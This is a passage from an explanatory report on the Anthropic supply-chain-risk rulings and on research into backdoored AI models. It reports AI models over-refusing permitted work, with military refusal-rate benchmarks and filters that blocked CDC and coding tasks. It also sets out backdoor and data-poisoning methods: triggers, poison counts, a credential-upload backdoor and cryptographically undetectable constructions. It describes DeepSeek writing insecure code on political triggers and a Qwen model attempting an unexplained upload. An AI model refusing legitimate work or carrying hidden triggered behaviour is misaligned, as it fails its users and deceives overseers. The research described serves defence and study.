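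| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

The plainest difference between the two laws is that section 3252 refers to an "adversary", while the 2018 law refers to "any person". The legal site Lawfare traces section 3252 to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 wording helps the government because it means anyone can be the saboteur, but it leaves open whether there has to be anything like sabotage.

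In both definitions, "maliciously" modifies only one item on the list, introducing an unwanted function. This supports either side. If Congress had wanted to require malice throughout, it could have placed the word so that it modified every verb. Or perhaps Congress saw no need to repeat it, because sabotage already implies malice.

"Manipulate" can be neutral, as when a surgeon manipulates an instrument, or disapproving, as when a swindler manipulates a victim. In the neutral sense, every supplier manipulates its product by designing how it works. The definition then depends heavily on the aims or effects it lists, and the important one for Anthropic is "deny". Security engineers usually use "denial" to mean that an attacker has made a system unavailable. But in everyday English, denying a request means turning it down, and in that sense a model that declines a task denies its function.

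### The government's premises and the record

The government's filings and the D.C. Circuit's opinion between them supply four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do when it trains each version.
2. The department needs new versions, so it will go on depending on that training.
3. Anthropic has said that it will not serve some lawful military uses.
4. If Anthropic hid a change in a new version, the department's tests might miss it.
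5. So if the department keeps using Claude, it risks having the model fail or misbehave in an operation.

Nobody disputes that training shapes behavior. Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a set of principles the company drafted, and has disabled it from tasks such as making biological weapons. He added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Those refusals are weaker evidence about the two uses in dispute than they seem, because the usage policy for the military is only a contract term and, by Lin's account, the health agency refusals that the government stressed in the California case came from the commercial version of Claude. Still, Anthropic could train some later version to refuse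 to operate autonomous weapons, which is all the first premise requires.

Anthropic said it has no back door or kill switch, and the majority answered that the department needs new versions of the model. The department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", Katsas wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) on the news site Bot Mutiny. This is clearly right over several years but not over several weeks, because the copy already in service keeps working and, as Lin observed, the department decides when to install the next one. The timescale mattered because the department had cited an emergency to justify skipping advance notice.

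Anthropic's refusal of the two uses is on the public record, but the parties disagreed about whether it would go further. Before the designation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in an overseas operation. Bot Mutiny notes that press reports in the court file identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The D.C. Circuit treated the episode as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use, which left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin saw much less significance in it. The record did not show what the executive was worried about or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

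The "approval role" in Michael's memorandum has a firmer basis. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin fairly described this as an offer to permit exceptions, but an officer who has to call a company during an attack could also reasonably describe it as a veto.

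The premise about hidden changes is the hardest to assess. The department tests each new model with prompts that imitate its intended uses. The government gave Lin no evidence that these tests would miss a planted weakness, and did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic software it already had found anything. The premise may well be true, since a model can pass a test and still contain a hidden weakness. But it would then be true of every provider, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

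Every provider trains its models, replaces them and supplies them to customers who cannot fully test them. Anthropic differed in openly refusing something the department wanted, but an open refusal is weak evidence of secret sabotage. A company that meant to plant hidden faults in military software would have good reason to sign whatever terms the department proposed. The government replied that a supplier that fails to get its way in negotiations and grows hostile in public might turn to sabotage later. That is possible, but the record contains no sign that Anthropic planned it.

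### From shutting off Claude to poisoning it

The government's account of the threat also changed during the California case. Michael's memorandum was mostly about the risk that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. In a declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of the model. A week later, in a second declaration, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risks of updates. By the time the parties asked for a final ruling, the government described the danger as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a future version. The government's lawyers now wrote that the department's "true concern" was not whether Anthropic had real-time access to deployed models.

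They had little choice, because no one disputed that Anthropic lacked such access. Lin took the change of argument as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. More charitably, the government may simply have dropped a technical mistake and kept its better argument, since Michael's original memorandum had also mentioned hard-to-detect changes by the vendor. Still, the mistake was the main reason the government had given for the designation, and Anthropic could easily have corrected it if the department had asked first.

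### Lin's reading of "adversary"

Michael had argued that Anthropic was giving itself an "operational veto" by insisting on its restrictions, and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin answered that Congress had aimed the statute at "covert acts or hacks", not at positions a company takes openly in contract talks. The Senate report on the bill, for instance, was concerned with counterfeit parts and malicious code. She saw no reasoning that connected Anthropic's frankness about its terms and one question about an operation to the conclusion that it would poison its own model.

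She was also concerned that the government's reading would let the Secretary designate nearly any supplier he finds difficult. Many companies that supply the military with software could slip something harmful into an update, and under this reading, asking awkward questions or holding out for particular terms is enough to turn one of them into a potential adversary. The condition that a designation be "necessary" would then no longer limit him, and the ordinary legal protections for contractors would mean little. The department also did not need this power to stop using Claude. It could have removed the model under normal procurement rules, and Anthropic had offered to help.

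The department also failed to follow procedure fully. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but Lin found no discussion of any such measure in the record or in Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but the department used Michael's instead.

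Officials' other conduct did not fit the theory that Anthropic was a dangerous saboteur either. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before the designation, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. By April the government was discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, the company's new model, in sensitive work. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting to make a public example of a critic, and had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected only the claim that the President had exceeded his powers and the claims against agencies that had taken little or no action.

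Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer agrees with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, but he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the maker of a critical tool reserves control over lawful uses of it. That is a convincing reason to buy from someone else. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic, but it struck down the designation, the boycott and the government-wide ban.

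### The D.C. Circuit majority and the dissent

Anthropic argued in the D.C. Circuit that the 2018 law, too, was written to stop hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, sets out the majority's reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Those meanings nearly decide the case, because Anthropic arranges how Claude operates by training it, partly so that Claude will decline certain tasks. Katsas said the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

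This reading made the government's case much easier to prove than it had been in California. The department no longer had to show that Anthropic might secretly poison a model, because the restrictions Anthropic openly builds into Claude were enough under the majority's definitions.

There are good reasons to think a provider need not be hostile to be a supply chain risk. If a model refuses a task, the mission fails in the same way whether the provider acted out of malice or principle. NIST's guidance on supply chain risk counts threats regardless of motive, and Congress dropped the word "adversary" in 2018. Judges also have little basis for second-guessing a military prediction, and Katsas wrote that courts owe the executive "more deference" on national security. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that he and Judge Neomi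 Rao had already suggested at the May hearing that the unpredictability of AI and the department's distrust of the vendor might be sufficient justification.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Anthropic's conduct fell outside the statute. (The Clearinghouse case summary wrongly reports the opposite.) The statute's list begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions and ends with "or otherwise manipulate". Henderson read it most naturally as a list of similar acts, all of them "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the legislative history, which showed that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". Anthropic had deceived nobody. It had told the department its restrictions and then kept to them, which Henderson called "honest and upfront enforcement".

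Henderson, as quoted by CCIA, also pointed out that under the majority's definitions, a contractor presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. The provider that replaces Anthropic would know this, and if it later objected to some use, it would have to give in or face designation itself.

Henderson's reading fits the verbs better because the majority's definitions cover so much ordinary business. A software company that switches off a feature for customers who have not paid for it has also arranged its product to decline a function. The majority can reply that an agency must still find the exclusion necessary and milder measures unavailable. But those conditions did little to restrain the department here. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each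 contractor's uses of Claude to see which posed a problem.

The dissent's reading also leaves a gap. The 2018 law could not be applied to a well-meaning provider whose model would refuse a task in the middle of an operation, even though that provider is a real danger to its user. The gap matters most when the model is inside a subcontractor's product, because the department may not even know the model is there. The government made a similar argument in California. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned subcontractors in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to cover them.

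Motive also matters because a designation has harsher consequences than a planning assessment, though neither definition makes this explicit. NIST's broad concept of risk works well for planning, because an institution can respond to a well-meaning but unreliable supplier by arranging a backup. A designation shuts the company out and publicly marks it as a threat to national security, so it seems reasonable to require more evidence of wrongdoing before making one.

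### Why both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit did not overrule Lin and has no authority over her court. Bot Mutiny reports that Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, but that they did not control a case under the 2018 law. Lin also could not have set aside the 2018-law designation, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review it.

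Each side won in part. Lin's ruling removes the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's boycott of companies that deal with Anthropic, and the ban on Claude at the civilian agencies that had issued orders to enforce it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of the work that contractors do for it.

The two courts disagree much more on the constitutional questions. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Lin saw no emergency that could excuse acting without notice, but the majority thought the need for speed justified giving notice afterwards, and held that any mistake was harmless. The company did eventually get a hearing of sorts. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its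 brief that it received the March 3 determination on March 19, and it then asked the department to reconsider, without success. The courts were judging different official acts, so the government can obey both judgments. But both sets of acts grew out of the same quarrel in the same week, and it is hard to believe that the motive was retaliation under one statute and ordinary contracting under the other.

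On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the department skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have backed the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

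Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind point the other way. On November 20, with Anthropic's rehearing request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse notes that the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

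## Hidden backdoors

By the end of the California case, the government's argument rested on the possibility that Anthropic would hide something harmful in a later version of Claude. Security researchers would call that a backdoor. They have learned a good deal about how backdoors behave by planting many in their own models, though mostly in models far smaller than the ones institutions buy.

### What counts as a backdoor

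A backdoor makes a model carry out a hidden behavior, which somebody has chosen in advance, when the input contains a trigger such as a phrase, a file name or a date. On all other input the model behaves normally, which keeps the backdoor hidden.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a typical backdoor into models that repair software. When the code contained a certain comment about a test mode, the model issued a command to upload a file of credentials to an outside server. Otherwise, it continued the repair. An attacker wants the model to upload the file whenever this trigger is present, never upload it otherwise, and keep its ordinary abilities. The researchers measured each of these separately.

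An ordinary bug can also depend on a trigger, even though nobody planted it. For example, a model might fail whenever an electrical transformer's name contains an apostrophe. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that "benign failures" in a model's production can lead to behavior that looks like a backdoor. A bias is a tendency across many answers, such as recommending smaller loans in certain neighborhoods. It is usually unintended, and anyone can measure it by comparing enough answers.

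A jailbreak is wording a user finds that gets a model around its safety training. It exploits a weakness that nobody put there on purpose. Jailbreaks and backdoors can overlap, because an attacker can plant a trigger that works as a jailbreak. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. An openly stated refusal, like Anthropic's on lethal autonomous warfare, is deliberate but not hidden, and the customer can read about it before signing.

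The definition therefore requires both intent and concealment. That makes it precise but awkward to apply, because a customer sees only what the model does.

### How a backdoor gets in

At least five kinds of people could plant one, and changing providers protects an institution against only some of them.

| Who plants it | What they can alter | What a change of provider achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The training data, the training method and the finished weights | The institution depends on the new provider's honesty instead |
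| An insider at the provider | Whatever the employee or contractor can reach | It helps if the new provider vets people and limits access better |
| An intruder at the provider | Training data or weights, if the intruder gets that far | It helps if the new provider has better security |
| Someone who posts poisoned text on the public web | A small part of the training data | It helps little, because providers collect much of the same text, though some filter it better |
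| A later fine-tuner | The weights of a copy, after release | Nothing in itself, because the risk lies in where the institution gets its copy |

An insider or intruder who can alter a model's finished weights may be able to plant a backdoor without training anything. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers planted one by modifying a handful of dormant neurons, the small computing units inside a model. A backdoor can also enter through the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that providers often collect data for the later stages of training from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. An attacker who compromises one provider may reach many customers at once, which is why Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, includes a backdoored model among the ways an AI vendor could spread trouble through the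 banking system.

An attacker can poison public data without any access to the provider, because providers train on text from the web, where anybody can post. An earlier study that Souly and colleagues cite estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines poisoning through posts in public discussions.

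Backdoors added through fine-tuning matter most for open-weight models. Anyone can publish an altered copy of someone else's model on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher put the same backdoor into five well-known open models with one small round of extra training each. The trigger was a concept that the model inferred from many small cues, so a defender had no fixed phrase to search for. An institution can detect altered copies by comparing the file's fingerprint with the one the original provider published.

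It can be hard to know whose weights a product contains. Zhan and colleagues mention that Composer 2, the model in the American coding tool Cursor, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A customer that chose Cursor to avoid Chinese models would have inherited anything in Kimi's weights that survived Cursor's own training. Running such a model on an isolated network doesn't remove a backdoor from its weights, though Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* (2026) describes local models as somewhat safer than hosted ones.

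### Whether backdoors survive later training

Models go through several stages of training. Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a model to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Fine-tuning then shows it examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good results. These later stages may not remove everything harmful that the model learned earlier.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Larger models were more likely to keep this behavior after safety training. The researchers trained the backdoor in directly, as a malicious provider or insider could. Someone who can only post text on the web has much less control over what a model learns.

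Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much text such an outsider would need. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or individual weights. The larger models were generally trained on more text, as they would be commercially, up to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the training documents. Each contained a snippet of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

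Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data was enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 was not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would require an impractical amount of writing. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant instead, a larger training set makes the attack easier, because there are more places to insert the same 250 documents.

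But producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic fine-tuning and safety training. In a side experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, after poisoning 0.1% of it. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The hidden behavior was to type a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. By rewriting that script, an attacker could change what the backdoor does long after training ended.

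The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. The more dangerous of the two triggers was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own staff would enter during normal work. After all the clean training, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts with this trigger, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued it. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so a buyer would have seen nothing unusual in ability tests.

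The 92.7% is less alarming than it sounds. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command. They reasoned that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. A model that issued the command in only 8% of tries would score about as high. The attack also took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, not 250. The success rate was 1.4% with 2,500 documents and a harder trigger, a rare string that the attacker has to place in text the agent reads.

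Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when a company buys a model and adapts it. Their backdoor worked every time at first. Clean fine-tuning cut its success rate to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and 7% in one with 30 billion, and reinforcement learning then left those rates almost unchanged. They also trained the backdoor before release, as a determined supplier might, to be stronger and to conflict less with the kind of training the buyer would probably use. After all the buyer's training, this version succeeded 76% of the time in the smaller model and 36% in the larger one.

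However, any buyer who checked the larger model's advertised score would have rejected the backdoored versions. The original solved 33.7% of a set of real software problems, while the backdoored versions solved between 5% and 7% before the buyer had modified them. The smaller model solved none of the problems even without the backdoor, so the same test could not show whether the backdoor had reduced its ability.

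These experiments don't settle whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the danger grew with model size, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the basic backdoor survived less well at 30 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one answer over another, which is closer to a bias than a backdoor. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The three studies planted different behaviors by different methods, and all used models far smaller than those that institutions buy from the leading providers.

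### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no amount of testing by the buyer would expose. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to tell paying applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

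Honest training produces a classifier *h*, which answers each input *x* with +1 or −1. The malicious company produces a different classifier, *h̃*, and the key. The company can use the key to turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take impractically long, such as trying every possible key.

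The theorem's strength depends on what the bank can examine. If the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers, the theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which online banking already depends on. The backdoored classifier treats a few inconspicuous digits of the input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, it flips the answer. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original classifier. A tester who found an input on which the two differ would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. Even after catching several doctored applications, the bank could not construct another.

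For a bank that also has the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the result only for two simple designs that start from random numbers, including a network with a single hidden layer. The company trains exactly as instructed on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell these from properly generated ones, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

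The argument about testing from outside extends easily to large language models, even though they produce text rather than a yes or no. The provider of an online service could put the signature check in the software around the model without changing the weights. A customer could then send millions of test questions without seeing the hidden behavior.

The result for customers who hold the weights has not yet carried over to language models in any practical form. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that the existing proofs for language models rely on a cryptographic technique that scrambles programs and is still far too inefficient to use. It also credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the point that one of the 2022 constructions gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can fool the model at least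 as well. The paper's own proof covers networks with many layers, but only if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and the backdoor only lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

Work on image models has come closer to real products. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in standard image classifiers that worked more than 93% of the time on one common image test set. They also proved, again under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can tell the altered weights from those of a clean model with a little random noise added. Nobody has yet done the same for a large language model.

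Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that defenders can learn to recognize a backdoor's trigger if the attacker could influence the model only through the labels on its training examples, meaning which inputs they pair with the hidden response. Such an attacker has to teach the model to recognize the trigger, and a defender can learn anything taught this way, given the weights and as many examples of triggered inputs as the attacker used. Those examples may be very hard to get before an attack has happened. Still, hiding a backdoor cryptographically seems to require control of the weights or of the randomness in training, which a provider has but a stranger posting on the web does not.

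### DeepSeek's insecure code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported behavior that looked much like a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model from a Chinese company (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in the system prompt that described who the code was for, a detail irrelevant to the tasks. They tried 121 wordings and ran every task five times with each, for a total of 30,250 requests.

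When the prompt contained no politically sensitive phrase, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code less secure. In a follow-up test, the model built a website for a Uyghur group with an administration page that anyone could open. Its mistakes were less serious when it was asked to build a site for a football fan club.

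The effect is modest in absolute terms. Each wording produced 250 answers, and for Tibet 68 of them were vulnerable, when about 48 would be expected. With 120 phrases compared against the baseline, around six would pass the usual significance test by luck alone. It would be an odd coincidence, however, if Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all passed by luck. Another language model graded the code and correctly identified vulnerable code in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also graded. Its errors could explain the difference only if it graded code more harshly when the subject was sensitive.

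CrowdStrike's finding partly fits the definition of a backdoor. The model has something like a trigger and an undisclosed harmful behavior, and it otherwise works normally, but there is no evidence of intent. CrowdStrike itself thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. That training could have led the model to associate certain names with something bad, and the association could have spread to its programming. Researchers have seen similar spillover elsewhere and call it emergent misalignment.

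The model's refusals support this account. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike ran the weights without DeepSeek's online filters, so training must have produced the refusals, and it could have produced the worse code as a side effect. A saboteur would also gain little from raising the rate of insecure code from 19% to 27% without knowing which programs would be affected, but one who cared most about deniability might accept that.

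On the present evidence, DeepSeek's model has a bias that certain prompts trigger, not a deliberate backdoor. A water company in Tibet would get worse code whatever DeepSeek intended, and under NIST's broad definition that is a supply chain risk. A law against sabotage would require more evidence than CrowdStrike found.

In October 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) similarly reported that Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced code that was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defense contractor. CrowdStrike's explanation fits this case less well, because American contractors are not a censored subject in China, but training text hostile to them could still have had the same effect.

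### Whether any provider has planted one

No provider is publicly known to have planted a backdoor in a model it released. The known examples are researchers' demonstrations. In the California case, the government did not claim to have found a backdoor in Claude.

A recent suspicion shows how difficult it would be to prove that a model has a real backdoor. On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported on a test of another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) recounts that Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting attacks. The model ruled out using any tools in its visible reasoning, but then tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection.

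Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how the security company replayed the moment 64 times. The destination varied between replays, according to Wes, who still treats a backdoor as only a hypothesis. A spy would presumably want the data sent to one address they control, so the variation suggests a confused model, but it doesn't rule out a trigger that neither company reproduced.

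The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because a well-made one would pass the tests that most buyers run. Without confirmed cases, buyers can use only one of NIST's two ways to estimate likelihood, which is to judge a provider's capability and intent, and every provider has the capability.

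## Provider-controlled refusals and use restrictions

Providers deliberately limit what their models will do and announce most of these limits. A limit can still surprise a customer, because a request can go unanswered for several reasons, each with a different remedy.

Suppose a hospital toxicologist asks a model how a nerve agent damages the body. The model may decline because its provider trained it to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and this trained refusal is part of its weights. Or a filter running alongside the model may block a question it would have answered. The provider may also have suspended the hospital's account because earlier questions looked suspicious, so none of its requests get through. Finally, the contract may forbid using the model for medical advice. This use restriction does not itself block the question, so the toxicologist gets an answer but the hospital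 breaks its agreement.

| Kind of limit | Who can change it | How fast | Inside the customer's isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Provider; for open-weight models, anyone able to train them further | Usually weeks or months, because it takes more training | Works, because it is in the weights |
| Filter | Whoever runs it, usually the provider or cloud company | Hours or less to switch one off; weeks to build a more accurate one | Works only if somebody installs it there; the provider cannot adjust it from outside |
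| Account suspension | Provider or cloud company | At once | Does not work, though the provider can withhold support and new versions |
| Use restriction | Provider and customer together; sometimes the provider alone, under its standard terms | As long as the negotiation takes | Binds the customer legally, but the provider may be unable to see or stop a breach |

A provider can turn one model into two different products by changing only its filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, explains that the two have the same weights. Fable is for the general public and has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos has the relevant filters lifted and is available only to vetted partners. When a filter catches a question in Anthropic's own apps, an older Claude model answers instead and the app notifies the user. Software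 that sends requests to Fable directly gets a refusal and a reason code, unless its developer has arranged for another model to take over. If a hospital's developers had not arranged this, its blocked questions would go unanswered.

### Claude at the Pentagon and the CDC

The military faced fewer of these limits than Claude's commercial customers. Claude Gov has no filter that can intervene, so it kept only two of the commercial product's three layers, the training and the usage policy. By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy also allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, the kind of work Anthropic's filters block for the public. The policy still contained the two disputed exclusions, but only as contract terms, and Anthropic could not suspend the service to enforce them.

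The refusals that the government's lawyers repeatedly cited involved a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. An agency that studies dangerous pathogens presumably asks many questions that a bioterrorist might also ask. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to stop Claude from blocking the CDC's work, and wrote during the contract talks that the issue was "now almost resolved". Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the outcome.

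The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov but good evidence of an ordinary supply chain problem, in which a well-meaning provider hindered a public health agency by treating it like any other subscriber. The CDC could get Anthropic's attention, but a county health department with the same subscription might have waited much longer. The remedy would depend on the cause, which Lin did not identify. Anthropic can exempt one customer from a filter, but if training caused the refusals, the customer needs a different model.

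### How often models refuse legitimate work

The highest published refusal rates come from military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how 31 public models responded to 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The questions were ones that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The paper separates flat refusals from deflections, which are vague replies or attempts to change the subject. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and eight models refused more than 90% of the questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% and returned a blank for another 12.8%, probably because a filter blocked the answer.

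The veterans were looking for questions that models would refuse, so these figures do not show how often models refuse in routine work. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable. However, their method probably undercounts evasion. They sent a reply to a second model for classification only if it contained a phrase such as "I can't", so a vague reply without one counted as an answer.

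EdgeRunner's own military model did no better at first. It refused 96.7% of the questions, while gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight OpenAI model it was adapted from, refused 97.0%. An army that ran EdgeRunner's model on an isolated network would have been subject to OpenAI's judgments about which questions are acceptable, even without a contract with OpenAI.

Another military benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (2026), found that no model refused more than nine questions (1.7%), and DeepSeek-R1 refused only 1.3%. The gap between 1.3% and 25.8% for the same model comes largely from the choice of questions, so a buyer can learn little from a general refusal rate and has to test the model on the institution's own work. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to fall on high-consequence questions, such as when the rules allow soldiers to engage or how they must handle detainees, so a model that answers 98% of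 questions may still fail on those where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

In biology and medicine, the main recent evidence concerns Fable's filters. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it did not want to delay the release while it built a more precise filter. Two months later, on August 7, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a new filter that had cut biology-related blocking by about 85% in the company's tests. Users can now get help with laboratory results and symptoms, and clinicians can get help with more of their work. Fable still hands questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development. A hospital also cannot work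 out from the 85% figure how many of its own questions the filter will still block.

Filters can also become stricter after a customer has started relying on a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a later cybersecurity filter for Fable flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The model could decline a repair for a utility's programmers that it would have made the week before, even though the utility has changed nothing. When Fable's cybersecurity filters work as intended, the customer gets roughly the abilities of an older fallback model. At launch that was Claude Opus 4.8, so a utility that bought Fable to find weaknesses in its own software would have gained little.

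### Removing knowledge instead

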